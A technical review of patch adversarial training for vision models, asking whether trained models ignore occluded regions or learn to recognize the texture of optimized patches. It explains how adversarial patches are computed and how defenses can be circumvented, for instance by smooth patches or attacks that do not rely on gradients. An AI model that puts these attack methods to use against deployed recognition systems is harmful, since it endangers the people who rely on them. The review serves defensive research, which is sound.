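# Patch adversarial training in vision models: ignoring any occluded region or recognizing the texture of optimized patches

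## Patch attacks, patch adversarial training and the question it leaves open

Patch adversarial training is a way of making image-recognition models harder to fool. The model trains on ordinary pictures mixed with pictures in which a small region carries an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to make it err, and is rewarded for the right answer on both. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks computed against it as it learns. It is unclear whether a model that handles the patched pictures correctly has learned to ignore anything that covers part of a scene, or only to recognize computed patches and ignore those.

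### Adversarial patches

Early work on fooling image models mostly used changes spread over the whole picture and too faint for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead computed a conspicuous, colourful pattern, printed it and placed it on a table next to a banana, so that a classifier (a model that gives each picture a single label) would identify a toaster. They argued that a photograph may show several things while only one label counts as correct, so a classifier has to pick out the most salient item, and a computed pattern can be more salient than any real object.

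Other attackers have put computed patterns on eyeglass frames to defeat face recognition, or on stickers for stop signs. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) described what these attacks have in common as adversarial occlusion, in which something whose appearance the attacker chose covers part of the view. Detectors, which draw a box around every object they find, have the same weakness. The usual attack on them is a hiding attack, in which a person carries a patch to keep the detector from finding them.

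The arithmetic is short. Let x be the picture, stored as numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. Let m be a mask of the same size, with ones where the patch lies and zeros elsewhere, and let p be the content of the patch. The patched picture is

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Where the mask is zero the original pixel survives, and where it is one the patch value replaces it outright. So a patch does two things at once: it removes whatever was in the region, and it puts something else there.

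To find a harmful p, an attacker runs the usual training machinery in the other direction. Training a classifier f means adjusting its weights w to lower a loss L(f(x; w), y), a number that is large when the model gives the true label y a low probability. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the patch to raise the loss, a procedure known as gradient ascent. In the version that Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, set out, the region starts as random noise. The attacker runs the model on x', computes for every number in the patch whether a small increase would push the loss up or down, moves each number by a fixed step in the harmful direction, clips anything that has left the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. At the end the attacker keeps the patch that produced the highest loss along the way. (Rao and colleagues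 can also let the patch change position between steps.)

A patch made like this is image-specific: it fits one picture and may do little on the next. A printed sticker has to work in scenes the attacker has never seen, and for that Brown and colleagues computed a universal patch. They chose p to maximize

E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants, A is the operation that pastes the patch in, and the average E runs over many pictures x, locations l and transformations t such as rotation and scaling. For any one picture and position, the best image-specific patch is at least as damaging as the best universal one, since the universal patch is among the candidates the attacker could have picked. That makes image-specific patches the natural choice for training, and universal ones the more realistic threat.

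### The training objective

Rao and colleagues write the goal of patch adversarial training as

min over w of { E[ max over m, p of L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p; w), y) ] + E[ L(f(x; w), y) ] }

For each training picture, patch adversarial training finds the mask and content that most increase the current model's loss, within limits on the patch's size and position. It then chooses the weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses plus the ordinary loss on the same pictures without patches, which is included to keep the model accurate on clean input. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inner maximization and outer minimization for detectors, but allows a patch in every object's box.

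Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so training approximates it with a limited run of gradient ascent. Rao and colleagues train on CIFAR10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes, and one training step goes as follows.

1. The procedure draws a batch of 100 pictures and leaves half of them clean.
2. Each of the other 50 gets a square of random noise, 8 × 8 pixels, which covers 6.25 per cent of the picture and contains 192 adjustable numbers. The square has to stay out of the central 10 × 10 pixels, so that the object remains recognizable.
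3. With the weights frozen, 25 rounds of gradient ascent turn each square into a patch against the model as it stands at that moment.
4. The patches now stay fixed. The procedure computes the loss on the batch against the true labels and moves the weights one step in the direction that lowers it.
5. It throws the patches away. The next batch gets new ones, computed against the slightly changed model.

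Over 200 passes through 50,000 training images, this comes to roughly five million patches. The method's main attraction is that the model never trains on a fixed set of patches it could memorize, but the same procedure generates all of them.

Pasting ready-made adversarial patches at random into the training pictures takes less computation and is often also called patch adversarial training. According to *IPG* (2025), a paper on generating patches for training, this is the most common approach. Those patches do not change as the model changes, so the practice lacks step 3, which is essential to patch adversarial training as defined here.

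Li and colleagues point to a hazard closely related to the main question. If every training patch sat at the same place relative to the object's box, a detector could work out the box from the patch's position and do well in training without relying on the object itself. To prevent this, they place patches at random within the box. More generally, a model can pick up cues from a conspicuous patch as it can from anything else in the training pictures.

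### Busy patterns and gradual ones

Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour changes from place to place. A row of eight checkerboard pixels, with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, has the same average brightness as a row that fades evenly from 0 to 1. But the checkerboard row goes through four full cycles of dark and light, the most that eight pixels can hold, while the fade goes through half of one. The jumps between neighbouring pixels add up to 7 in the checkerboard row and 1 in the fade. The busy-looking checkerboard has high spatial frequency, and the smooth fade has low.

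Patches whose pixels can take any value tend to be busy, and the procedure above largely explains why. The patch starts as noise, which is already busy. Each pixel value then moves a full step according to its own gradient, regardless of how neighbouring pixels change. If the loss rises when one pixel gets brighter and its neighbour gets darker, the two move apart, and no term in the objective pulls them back together. In their survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022) attribute the irregular, random-looking appearance of strong patches to this lack of constraints. *Guessing Smart* (2018) similarly reports that most attacks that alter the whole image produce high-frequency patterns, which are easy to distinguish from the original image.

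An adversarial patch doesn't need a busy texture, though. Attackers can make it smoother by adding a penalty on total variation. This is the sum of the jumps between neighbouring pixels, computed as in the eight-pixel example but over the whole patch. The more weight the penalty gets, the more the ascent has to rely on gradual changes of colour to raise the loss.

### Two rules that fit the same training

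A model is occlusion invariant if its answer does not depend on what fills a covered region. In the notation above, with x and m fixed, f(x') gives the same answer for every p, whether p is noise, a grey square, a photograph of a dog or a patch optimized with full access to the model's weights. An invariant model can still be wrong, for example when the mask hides the only part of the picture that identifies the object.

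No useful model can have this property for all pictures and all masks. Swapping one small square at a time can turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, and if no single swap changed the model's answer, it would have to give both photographs the same label. The definition therefore has to be limited to ordinary pictures and to masks that leave enough of the object visible. Even then, a real model will have the property only to some degree and for some sizes of region. The model also receives only x', so it would have to leave out the right region without m as an input.

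The rival explanation is that the model learns a patch-texture shortcut. Under this explanation, it learns to discount regions with a feature typical of the training patches, such as dense high-frequency colour, so f(x') gives the same answer only when p resembles those patches. The model has not learned to discount patches without that feature, so it uses them as evidence like any other part of the image.

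The word "shortcut" comes from a broader literature, including *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues use it for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. Their example is a network that seems to recognize cows but relies on the grass under them, so it fails when a cow stands on a beach. Test images from the same source as the training images cannot reveal this rule, because the cows in them also stand on grass.

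In patch adversarial training, the busy texture of the patches could serve as a shortcut. It tends to appear in the attacked half of each batch, and the clean half has nothing similar except the occasional natural texture. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) attempts to test whether a cue's reliability early in training changes the rule a network learns. By that measure, patch texture would be a good cue from the first batch.

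A model can learn a texture rule if texture predicts what the training rewards, whether or not networks generally favour texture. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that networks rely on it heavily. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this for convolutional networks, a common design for image models, and find that local shape counts for more. "Texture" here can include more than high frequencies. A model could rely on typical colours, the hard edge of a square, or some unnamed statistical regularity of gradient-optimized patterns.

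### Why the difference matters in use

Defenders usually test a model with patches from the same kind of attack that supplied the training patches. A model can pass this test whether it has learned to ignore any occluded region or to recognize the texture of optimized patches. The two rules lead to different behaviour when other content covers the region, and the defender does not control what that content will be. An attacker may print something that looks like a cartoon or a patch of soft colour, and on an ordinary street, umbrellas, lamp posts and other people's shoulders can cover the region without any attacker.

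Testing on "unseen" patches is less informative than the word suggests, because the term covers several procedures. *IPG* tests a trained model first on the patches used in training and then on new ones, generated by running the same attack again on the trained model. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), which studies patch detectors, instead tests on patches held out of training. How well either test measures generalization beyond the training patches depends on how different the new ones look.

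Test results also depend on how much the attacker knows about the model. A transferred patch is made against one model and then tried unchanged on another. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) is a public test set of ten such patches, computed jointly against three standard classifiers and each pasted onto 5,000 pictures with random shifts and rotations. It is quick to use, but Pintor and colleagues call the result an approximation, because attacking the tested model directly measures its robustness more accurately. If a transferred patch fails, the model may be ignoring the patched region, or the patch may be poorly suited to that model.

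An adaptive attack closes part of this gap. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an adaptive attacker as one who knows the defence in full. Such an attacker optimizes the patch against the defended model itself. This is the stronger test of security, and Li and colleagues cite resistance to adaptive attacks as a chief reason for preferring adversarial training to filters that try to erase the patch first. It is a limited test of which of the two rules the model follows, because an attacker who starts from noise and moves free pixels in signed steps is repeating the training recipe and may produce more patches that look like those the model was trained on.

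Separating the rules therefore takes variety in the content, and the studies use four broad kinds:

- Optimized patches have pixels set freely by gradient steps, with no demand that they look natural or smooth.
- Naturalistic patches have to pass for ordinary pictures, and an attacker usually gets them by searching the inputs of an image generator, as *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) does with a text-guided diffusion model.
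- Smooth patches keep to low spatial frequencies, so that colour changes only gradually across them.
- Benign occluders are things nobody made to mislead a model, such as a hand, a parked car or a plain grey rectangle.

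## What the training objective rewards and what each explanation predicts

Patch adversarial training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, so the model can learn a shortcut, such as recognizing the texture of optimized patches, if that lowers the loss enough. How far this shortcut can lower the loss depends mainly on how thoroughly the training procedure searches for harmful patches.

### If training found the worst patch

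A perfect search would find the largest loss that any content p can cause on each training picture. No other content could cause a larger loss, whether it was noise, a photograph of a dog or a soft fade from blue to green.

The usual loss for a classifier is −log Pr(y), where Pr(y) is the probability the model gives the true label. The model can err only when Pr(y) is one half or less, which makes the loss at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss averages 0.07 over the training pictures, then at most 0.07/0.69 of them, or about a tenth, can have any patch that makes the model err. If a model with a patch-texture shortcut were fooled by smooth patches on many pictures, the search would find those patches and their losses would raise the average above 0.07.

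This bound covers only the training images and the permitted sizes and positions of the patch. It is also weaker than occlusion invariance. One patch might lower the probability of the true label from 0.99 to 0.6 while another leaves it unchanged, and the model would still classify the image correctly both times.

### What a few gradient steps reach

Wu and colleagues describe it as highly intractable to minimize a worst-case loss exactly. A patch of the kind Rao and colleagues use consists of 192 numbers with 256 possible values each, so it can take about 10^462 forms, and 25 rounds of gradient ascent cover about 25 of them. Following gradients works far better than guessing, but the patches all come from the same kind of search.

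The appearance of an optimized patch depends partly on the pixels it starts from. If two neighbouring pixels in a patch of noise both move up by the same fixed step, they keep their initial difference until one reaches the end of the range. Wu and colleagues instead slide a plain grey rectangle over the picture, keep the position where it raises the loss most, and then run between 7 and 50 steps of ascent inside it. In the 7-step version, each step is 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. If the ascent starts from the grey itself, every pixel ends on one of a few values about 32 levels apart, so the patch can't fade gradually from one shade to another. Li and colleagues start from the unaltered picture and shift each pixel by at most 64 levels, so the object still shows through the patch.

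In each case the procedure finds a loss that is no higher than the true worst case and may be much lower. Reducing this loss shows that the model copes with the patches the procedure finds, but it doesn't limit the harm from other patches. The gap can be large even for visually busy patches. Rao and colleagues trained a model on patches optimized for 25 steps, and its robust test error was 16.4 per cent against ten-step patches and 57.2 per cent against thousand-step patches.

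### A toy example

A model's margin is its score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. Suppose that in one picture the evidence outside the patch gives a margin of 4, and a busy patch contributes −10. Before patch training, the model counts the patch's contribution in full, so its margin is 4 − 10 = −6 and its answer is wrong.

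During training, the model learns to recognize busy texture and remove nine tenths of such a region's contribution. The busy patch's contribution shrinks from −10 to −1, which leaves a margin of 3 and a correct answer. A smooth patch has a weaker initial contribution of −6, but it barely triggers the texture rule, so the model removes only a fifth of its effect. The remaining −4.8 brings the margin to −0.8, and the answer is wrong.

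With two classes, and with scores read as log-odds, the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The shortcut has reduced the loss on the busy patch from 6.00 to 0.05. A model that ignored the region entirely would have a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.02, so moving from the shortcut to full invariance would reduce the loss by only another 0.03. The smooth patch has a loss of 1.17, so training on it would strongly favor changing the rule, but it has no effect on the weights if the procedure never generates it.

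### Adaptive attacks and gradient masking

Before training, the busy patch does more harm than the smooth one, 10 compared with 6. After training, the busy patch's harm falls to 1 and the smooth patch's to 4.8, so an adaptive attacker who can choose any content should switch to the smooth patch.

The same reasoning applies during training, because every batch uses new patches computed against the current model. If gradient ascent finds smooth patches once the busy ones stop working, later updates will penalize the texture rule. A pure shortcut can persist only while the search fails to find patches that expose it. The failure of strong adaptive attacks against the finished model is therefore evidence against a pure shortcut, provided that the attacker's gradients could have led to a smooth patch.

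Whether they could depends on how the texture rule switches on. Give each patch a busyness b between 0 and 1, and let it contribute −(6 + 4b) before any discount, which matches the two patches above. Suppose first that the discount grows gradually, so that the model removes a share 0.2 + 0.7b. The harm left over is

(6 + 4b) × (0.8 − 0.7b)

The harm is 1 for the busiest patch, 3.6 at b = 0.5 and 4.8 for the smoothest. Every small reduction in busyness increases the harm, so an attacker who starts with a busy patch can follow the gradient to a smooth one.

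Now suppose that the model removes nine tenths of a patch's harm when b is above 0.5 and one fifth otherwise. The remaining harm is still 1 at b = 1, but only 0.84 at b = 0.6. An attacker who starts with a busy patch and makes it slightly smoother finds that it gets weaker, and so makes it busier again. The attack fails because it never reaches b = 0.5, where the harm is 6.4 and the margin is −2.4.

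This is a case of gradient masking. Here it occurs together with a texture shortcut, but it is also a rival explanation, because a model might have learned nothing useful about patches and only become hard to attack by gradient ascent.

To check for masking, an evaluator can run the attack for longer, restart it from many places, or start it from a plain colour or a photograph instead of noise. They can also use attacks that do not depend on the tested model's gradients, such as transferred patches or attacks that need only the model's outputs. If any of these does more damage than the direct attack, the direct attack missed a weakness in the model. Li and colleagues attacked their detector directly through its full gradients and also tried transferred patches, which had little effect. That result is some evidence against masking, though transferred patches are a weak test.

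### Label leaking

Ordinary adversarial training, with faint changes over the whole picture, has shown that models do take advantage of a weak search. The cheapest attack there is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel once:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

The sign shows whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the loss, and ε is the size of the change. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a classifier on FGSM pictures made from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It classified 76.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and 88.7 per cent of pictures attacked with an ε of 8 levels, so the attack had made the pictures easier to classify.

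Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label y to compute the change, and the change is so simple and predictable that a model can learn to infer the label from it. They also trained and tested a classifier on a one-step attack that doesn't need the true label because it pushes towards the label the model rates least likely. Accuracy then fell from 77.3 per cent on unaltered pictures to 73.4 per cent on attacked ones, as expected of an attack. The leak also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

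Using the true label may not be the whole cause. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect when the attack does not use the true label, and describes it as a natural result of training on one-step attacks.

The patches in Rao and colleagues' training also depend on the true label, since the ascent raises the loss for that label. A patch could therefore reveal the label to the model. By Kurakin and colleagues' reasoning, taking 25 steps from random noise should make this much less likely than taking one step from the picture itself. Based on their definition of a leaked label, one could check for this by computing one patch with the true label and another without it, then seeing whether the model is right only when the patch was computed with the label.

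### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on attacks computed with a single gradient step can cause a more damaging failure called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few passes through the data, the model becomes very accurate on the training attack and loses nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) distinguishes this from overfitting to the training images, because the model has overfitted to the weaker attack. It also reports the same failure with a one-step attack other than FGSM.

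*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example on CIFAR10. At its best point, the model correctly classified 34.3 per cent of images perturbed with FGSM, the attack used in training, and 26.0 per cent of images from a ten-step attack. By the end of training, it correctly classified 76.6 per cent of the FGSM images but none from the ten-step attack. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the model seem much improved.

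He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested what such a network responds to. They gave each picture a random label, computed the FGSM change for that label, and counted how often the network predicted it. With ten classes, a normally trained network should predict the random label less than 10 per cent of the time. After catastrophic overfitting, the rate was about 40 per cent when ε was 8 levels and over 90 per cent when it was 16, so the network was largely responding to the FGSM change rather than the picture.

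They then removed one channel, a single learned filter, from the first layer of a network that classified 99.3 per cent of FGSM pictures correctly. Its accuracy on those pictures dropped to 13.0 per cent, while its accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by only 0.4 points. The channels that dominate after the collapse mostly detect high-frequency detail. This is close to the proposed patch-texture shortcut, in which a network learns a specialized response to the fine texture of the training attack alongside ordinary recognition.

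Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, attribute it to a learning shortcut caused by easy features in the data. Zhao and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, in which a hidden trigger pattern controls a model's answer. When they penalized the part of the FGSM change that was consistent within each class, the collapse did not occur, and final accuracy against the ten-step attack was 34.0 per cent instead of zero. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points to the loss of features that several classes share. These accounts may describe different parts of one process, but only He and colleagues' random-label test directly shows the network using information in the attack.

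The same thing may not happen with patches, because a patch is conspicuous and confined to one region, and patch training usually takes many more gradient steps. He and colleagues report that catastrophic overfitting can occur in multi-step training if the steps are few or large, and Wu and colleagues' shortest recipe uses seven large steps. Even so, that recipe produced a model that recognized 85 per cent of stop signs under a thousand-step sticker attack. The test used only 40 stop signs, but a full collapse would have produced a much lower recognition rate. The test would not detect a milder form, in which the model copes with busy patches of any strength but still fails on smooth ones.

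### When the patch helps to find the object

If patches are always placed at the same position on an object, a detector can also use them to locate the object, which Li and colleagues call information leakage. Their patches have sides equal to 0.28 times the diagonal of the object's box. A seated person in a box 60 pixels wide and 80 high has a diagonal of 100, so the patch is 28 pixels across. If the patch were always in the middle of the box, a detector could find nearly the right box without using any evidence from the person. It could take the centre of the patch as the centre of the box, divide the patch's side by 0.28 to get the diagonal, and guess the proportions from other seated people.

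Random placement weakens the cue but does not fully remove it. Li and colleagues draw the patch's position from a bell curve around the centre of the box, so the patch still roughly indicates the centre, and its size still depends on the box's diagonal. Their training also makes the cue less useful by altering only half of the small cells in each patch and leaving half of the boxes without a patch, so the detector must also find people without one.

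A detector that had learned this trick would treat the patch as evidence for a person, whereas under either occlusion invariance or the texture shortcut it would discount the patch. It would still have to recognize the patch, perhaps by its texture. A simple test would be to paste a patch on a picture of an empty wall, where a detector that relies on the patch might report a person. Li and colleagues present the leak as a possibility and place patches randomly as a precaution.

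### Occlusion cost and content cost

A single accuracy figure combines the harm from hiding part of the scene with the harm from what the patch puts in its place. It helps to separate the two. The occlusion cost is the accuracy a model loses when a neutral fill covers the region. The content cost is the further accuracy it loses when some other content replaces the neutral fill. Consider two invented models, each tested on the same pictures with the same region covered:

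| What covers the region | Model A, correct | Model B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| Neutral fill | 90% | 80% |
| Optimized patch | 88% | 79% |
| Smooth patch | 62% | 79% |

Occlusion alone lowers model A's accuracy by 5 points and model B's by 15. The content of an optimized patch lowers A's by a further 2 points and B's by 1, leaving A right 88 per cent of the time and B 79. A defender who tested only with optimized patches would therefore prefer A. But the content of the smooth patch lowers A's accuracy by a further 28 points and B's still by only 1. Model B is closer to occlusion invariance because its accuracy hardly depends on what covers the object, even though it depends heavily on seeing the whole object.

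A model that recognizes the texture of optimized patches might be more accurate with a patch than with a grey rectangle over the same region, because it might discount the patch but treat the rectangle as part of the object. A model that ignores any occluded region would give the same answer in both cases. Counting how many individual answers change with the region's content is a stricter test of this than comparing accuracy, because accuracy could be equal even if two fills caused errors on different images.

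Studies seldom report the harm a patch does by covering part of the picture separately from the harm its content does, though they do encounter the first kind. When Rao and colleagues let patches cover the centre of the picture, accuracy fell significantly, even in a model trained on patches of random, unoptimized values. Wu and colleagues' attack combines the two harms in sequence. It first uses a grey rectangle to find the position where covering the picture does the most harm, then takes gradient steps to make the patch's content more harmful.

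Measuring either effect requires a neutral fill, and grey is not neutral for every model. Wu and colleagues used a grey with the value 127.5 in all three colour channels, but their face-recognition model subtracts fixed averages of 129.2, 104.8 and 93.6 from the channels before processing a picture. The grey rectangle therefore enters the network as −1.7, 22.7 and 33.9, a distinct tint compared with the average face. Even a fill that came out as zero in every channel would have hard edges and could resemble a real surface. A more careful measurement would use several plain fills and report how much the results vary, because variation between colours would mean that the model is responding to the fill's content.

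### What the explanations predict

Another possible explanation is that the model learns to limit how much any single region can affect its answer, whatever the region contains. In the toy example, suppose the model keeps each region's contribution between −3 and 3. The margin is then at least 4 − 3 = 1, so no patch, busy or smooth, can change the answer. Some certified defences, which come with a proof that no patch of a given size can succeed, build in such a limit.

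Under a general cap, unlike under occlusion invariance, the content still counts, up to the limit. The cap also applies when nothing covers the scene, so it could hurt accuracy on images where one small detail decides the label, such as the number on a speed-limit sign.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts in its pure form. "Undefended" means a comparable model without patch training.

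| Content of the region | Occlusion invariance | Patch-texture shortcut | Gradient masking | Cap on any region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey fill | Occlusion cost only | About as harmful as for an undefended model | About as harmful as for an undefended model | Occlusion cost, plus a limited effect of the grey |
| Random noise | Same answers as with grey | Little harm if the noise looks enough like the training patches | About as harmful as for an undefended model | Limited harm |
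| Optimized patch | Same answers as with grey | Little harm, possibly less than grey | Little harm from direct gradient attacks, more from other attacks | Limited harm |
| Naturalistic patch | Same answers as with grey | Substantial harm where the patch lacks the training texture | Harm when the attacker does not depend on the model's gradients | Limited harm |
| Smooth patch | Same answers as with grey | Substantial harm | Harm when the attacker does not depend on the model's gradients | Limited harm |
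| Benign objects | Same answers as with grey | Little or no gain over an undefended model | Little or no gain over an undefended model | Some gain if the object would otherwise mislead the model |

The usual test, an optimized patch, does little to distinguish the explanations because a direct gradient attack may fail under all four. Smooth and naturalistic patches are more informative, but they are often weaker attacks even on undefended models, because the attacker has less freedom to choose the pixels. In the toy example, the smooth patch contributes −6 and the busy one −10 before any training. If a smooth patch does little harm to a trained model, an evaluator therefore needs to know how much it harms an undefended one.

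Occlusion invariance and a cap on each region's contribution are difficult to tell apart by accuracy alone, because under both the model's answer can stay the same whatever the covered region contains. The predicted probabilities are more informative, because under a cap they should shift with the content even when the answer does not. Covering a larger area or several regions at once also helps, because several capped contributions can add up to a wrong answer, whereas an invariant model should fail only when too little of the object remains visible.

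A real model may combine several of these mechanisms. It might almost completely ignore busy patches, partly limit the influence of everything else, and have gradients that are hard to follow. If the content of smooth patches did clearly less harm than in an undefended model, but much more than the content of busy patches, that would suggest such a mixture.

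## Training comparisons with random, grey and optimized patches

Training the same network several times and changing only what fills the training patch can help show whether patch adversarial training teaches a model to ignore any occluded region or to recognize the texture of optimized patches. Most researchers who have done this wanted a better defence, so they seldom tested the trained models on patch content that would distinguish these explanations, but their results still help to decide between the two.

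### Random values and optimized values

Rao and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Every patch was 8 × 8 pixels and lay outside the centre of the picture. They trained one model without patches and another with squares of random values at random places, which is close to Random Erasing, a common way of varying training pictures. They trained the rest with patches optimized by 25 steps of gradient ascent and placed in a fixed corner, at random places or at optimized places. To optimize the place, they tried shifting the patch by two pixels up, down, left and right after each gradient step, and kept the shift that raised the loss most.

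The table gives the clean error and the robust test error, which counts an image as an error if the model misclassifies it without a patch or if any of the attacker's attempts succeeds. The attacker optimizes the patch's content and location, making 30 attempts of 100 steps and 3 attempts of 1,000 steps on each image.

| Training patches | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, attacked | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, attacked |
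|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Random values, random places | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Optimized values, fixed corner | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Optimized values, random places | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Optimized values, optimized places | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

The fairest comparison of patch content is between the two models trained with patches at random places. Replacing random values with optimized ones cut the error from 99.9 to 63.3 per cent on CIFAR10 and from 79.9 to 16.4 per cent on traffic signs. Training on many images with covered regions is therefore not enough to stop the content of those regions from determining a model's prediction.

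Training on random patches probably teaches the model little because these patches cause few errors. Suppose each of the 192 numbers in a patch could raise or lower the model's score by one unit. In a random patch, most of these changes cancel, leaving a net change of about 14 units (the square root of 192), whereas gradient ascent could make all 192 changes go in the same direction. A model that gives the patch far too much weight will still classify most images with random patches correctly, so training does little to reduce that weight.

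Training on random squares gave some protection. Against a weak attack of ten steps, the model trained this way misclassified 54.7 per cent of CIFAR10 pictures, compared with 96.9 per cent for the model trained without patches. This advantage almost disappeared when the attack ran for a thousand steps.

The position of the patch during training matters as well as its content. On traffic signs, the model trained on optimized patches in a fixed corner did worse than the one trained on random values all over the border. Even a model without any patch training made errors on only 12.5 per cent of the signs when the patch was in that corner, so training there had little to teach. On CIFAR10, where patches in the corner are very harmful, the corner-trained model still had an error of 63.4 per cent with patches in the corner and 82.1 per cent with patches at random positions. What this model learned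 was partly tied to the patch's position, since a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and a simple rule for spotting patch texture should have carried over better.

The clean error hardly changed, and on CIFAR10 it fell slightly in most of the patch-trained models. Rao and colleagues suspect that patched pictures differ enough from clean ones that training on them does not interfere with ordinary recognition. This result is good for a defender, but it doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because if patched pictures are so distinct, a model should also find them easy to recognize as patched.

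All the test patches in these experiments had freely optimized pixels, like the training patches, and so did the universal patches that Rao and colleagues tried. One universal patch led to an error of 74.8 per cent without patch training and 9.1 per cent after training on patches with optimized values and positions. The table therefore cannot show whether the robust models ignore patches with other content.

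### Longer attacks on the same region

The attacks on the fixed corner can test occlusion invariance, though Rao and colleagues did not present them as such a test. The patch always covers the same 64 pixels, so only its content can differ between a short attack and a long one. For the model trained with optimized patch locations, the error on CIFAR10 was 11.1 per cent after three tries of 50 steps and 27.9 per cent after the full attack. The model therefore classified at least 16.8 per cent of the images correctly or incorrectly depending on the patch's content. For the model trained with random patch locations and 25 steps, the error rose from 13.2 to 51.0 per cent.

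Neither model is occlusion invariant, even in that one corner. Losing the covered pixels can't explain the errors, because the 11.1 per cent error rate is only about 2 percentage points above the clean error rate.

A similar pattern appears when the patch is placed at random locations and only the length of the attack changes. Each number below is the CIFAR10 error after three tries per image.

| Steps in the attack | No patches in training | Random values | Optimized values, 25 steps |
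|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.9% | 54.7% | 16.4% |
| 25 | 98.9% | 76.1% | 16.7% |
| 50 | 99.7% | 86.6% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 93.8% | 18.1% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 95.1% | 37.9% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 57.2% |

A longer attack finds stronger patches, so any model that gives some weight to the patch's content will make more errors. This explains the rise in the last column but not the flat stretch before it. Between 10 and 100 steps, error rises by 39 points for the model trained on random values and by less than 2 points for the model trained on optimized values. The second model's weakness appears only when the attack runs for much longer than the 25 steps used in training.

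Gradient masking would produce such a flat stretch. The usual ways around it are longer runs and more restarts, and both raise the error here. Increasing the number of 100-step runs from 3 to 30 raises it from 18.1 to 33.0 per cent. Three runs of 1,000 steps, also 3,000 steps in total, raise it to 57.2 per cent, so a long run finds weaknesses that many short runs miss.

The flat stretch would also appear if the model relied on the appearance of patches optimized for only a few steps. A patch optimized for 1,000 steps may develop patterns that never appear within 25 steps of random noise. But Rao and colleagues did not measure how a patch's appearance changes with the number of steps, so the successful patches could be smoother, busier or just better targeted.

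They also trained a model on 50-step patches at random locations. Its error under the strongest attack on CIFAR10 was 35.7 per cent, compared with 63.3 per cent after 25-step training, and it was 13.2 per cent when the patch was in the fixed corner. Doubling the number of steps used to optimize the patch's content therefore helped more than optimizing its location, which had reduced the error to 45.1 per cent. On traffic signs, however, the longer search made the error slightly worse, at 20.0 per cent instead of 16.4. A longer search makes the training patches more harmful and probably more varied, and it also makes masking harder to sustain, so the improvement on CIFAR10 is to be expected under any of the readings. But the flat stretch makes it unlikely that attack strength explains everything. The 25-step model has a weakness that begins roughly where its training search ended, and a test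 with patches that start from a plain colour or a photograph could show whether the patches' appearance contributes to it.

### Blank masks in the worst places

Other training methods keep the region plain and vary only its position. The best known is Cutout, which blanks out squares at random positions in the training images. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, asked whether blanking out the regions where it most harms classification would work better than blanking out random ones.

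They judged the result with PatchCleanser, a defence that classifies many copies of a picture with different parts masked. The simpler version uses nine masks, each 100 × 100 pixels, on a picture of 224 × 224. A picture counts as certified if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of these masks. Wherever a square patch covering up to 3 per cent of the picture sits, at least one mask hides it, so PatchCleanser returns the right label for a certified picture whatever the patch contains.

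Nine masks make only 45 distinct pairs, counting a mask paired with itself, so training can try them all and find the true worst case, which is impossible with optimized content. Saha and colleagues also devised Greedy Cutout, a search that takes 17 runs of the classifier instead of 45. It finds the single mask that raises the loss most, keeps it in place, and then finds the most harmful second mask. The version they recommend combines large and small masks and takes 26 runs.

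On ImageNet, with a ResNet classifier and patches covering 3 per cent of the picture, the share of certified pictures was as follows:

| Choice of masks in training | Certified |
|---|---|
| Random Cutout | 45.8% |
| Random pairs from the test masks | 45.1% |
| Masks over the region the classifier relies on most | 46.9% |
| Greedy Cutout, large and small masks | 51.2% |
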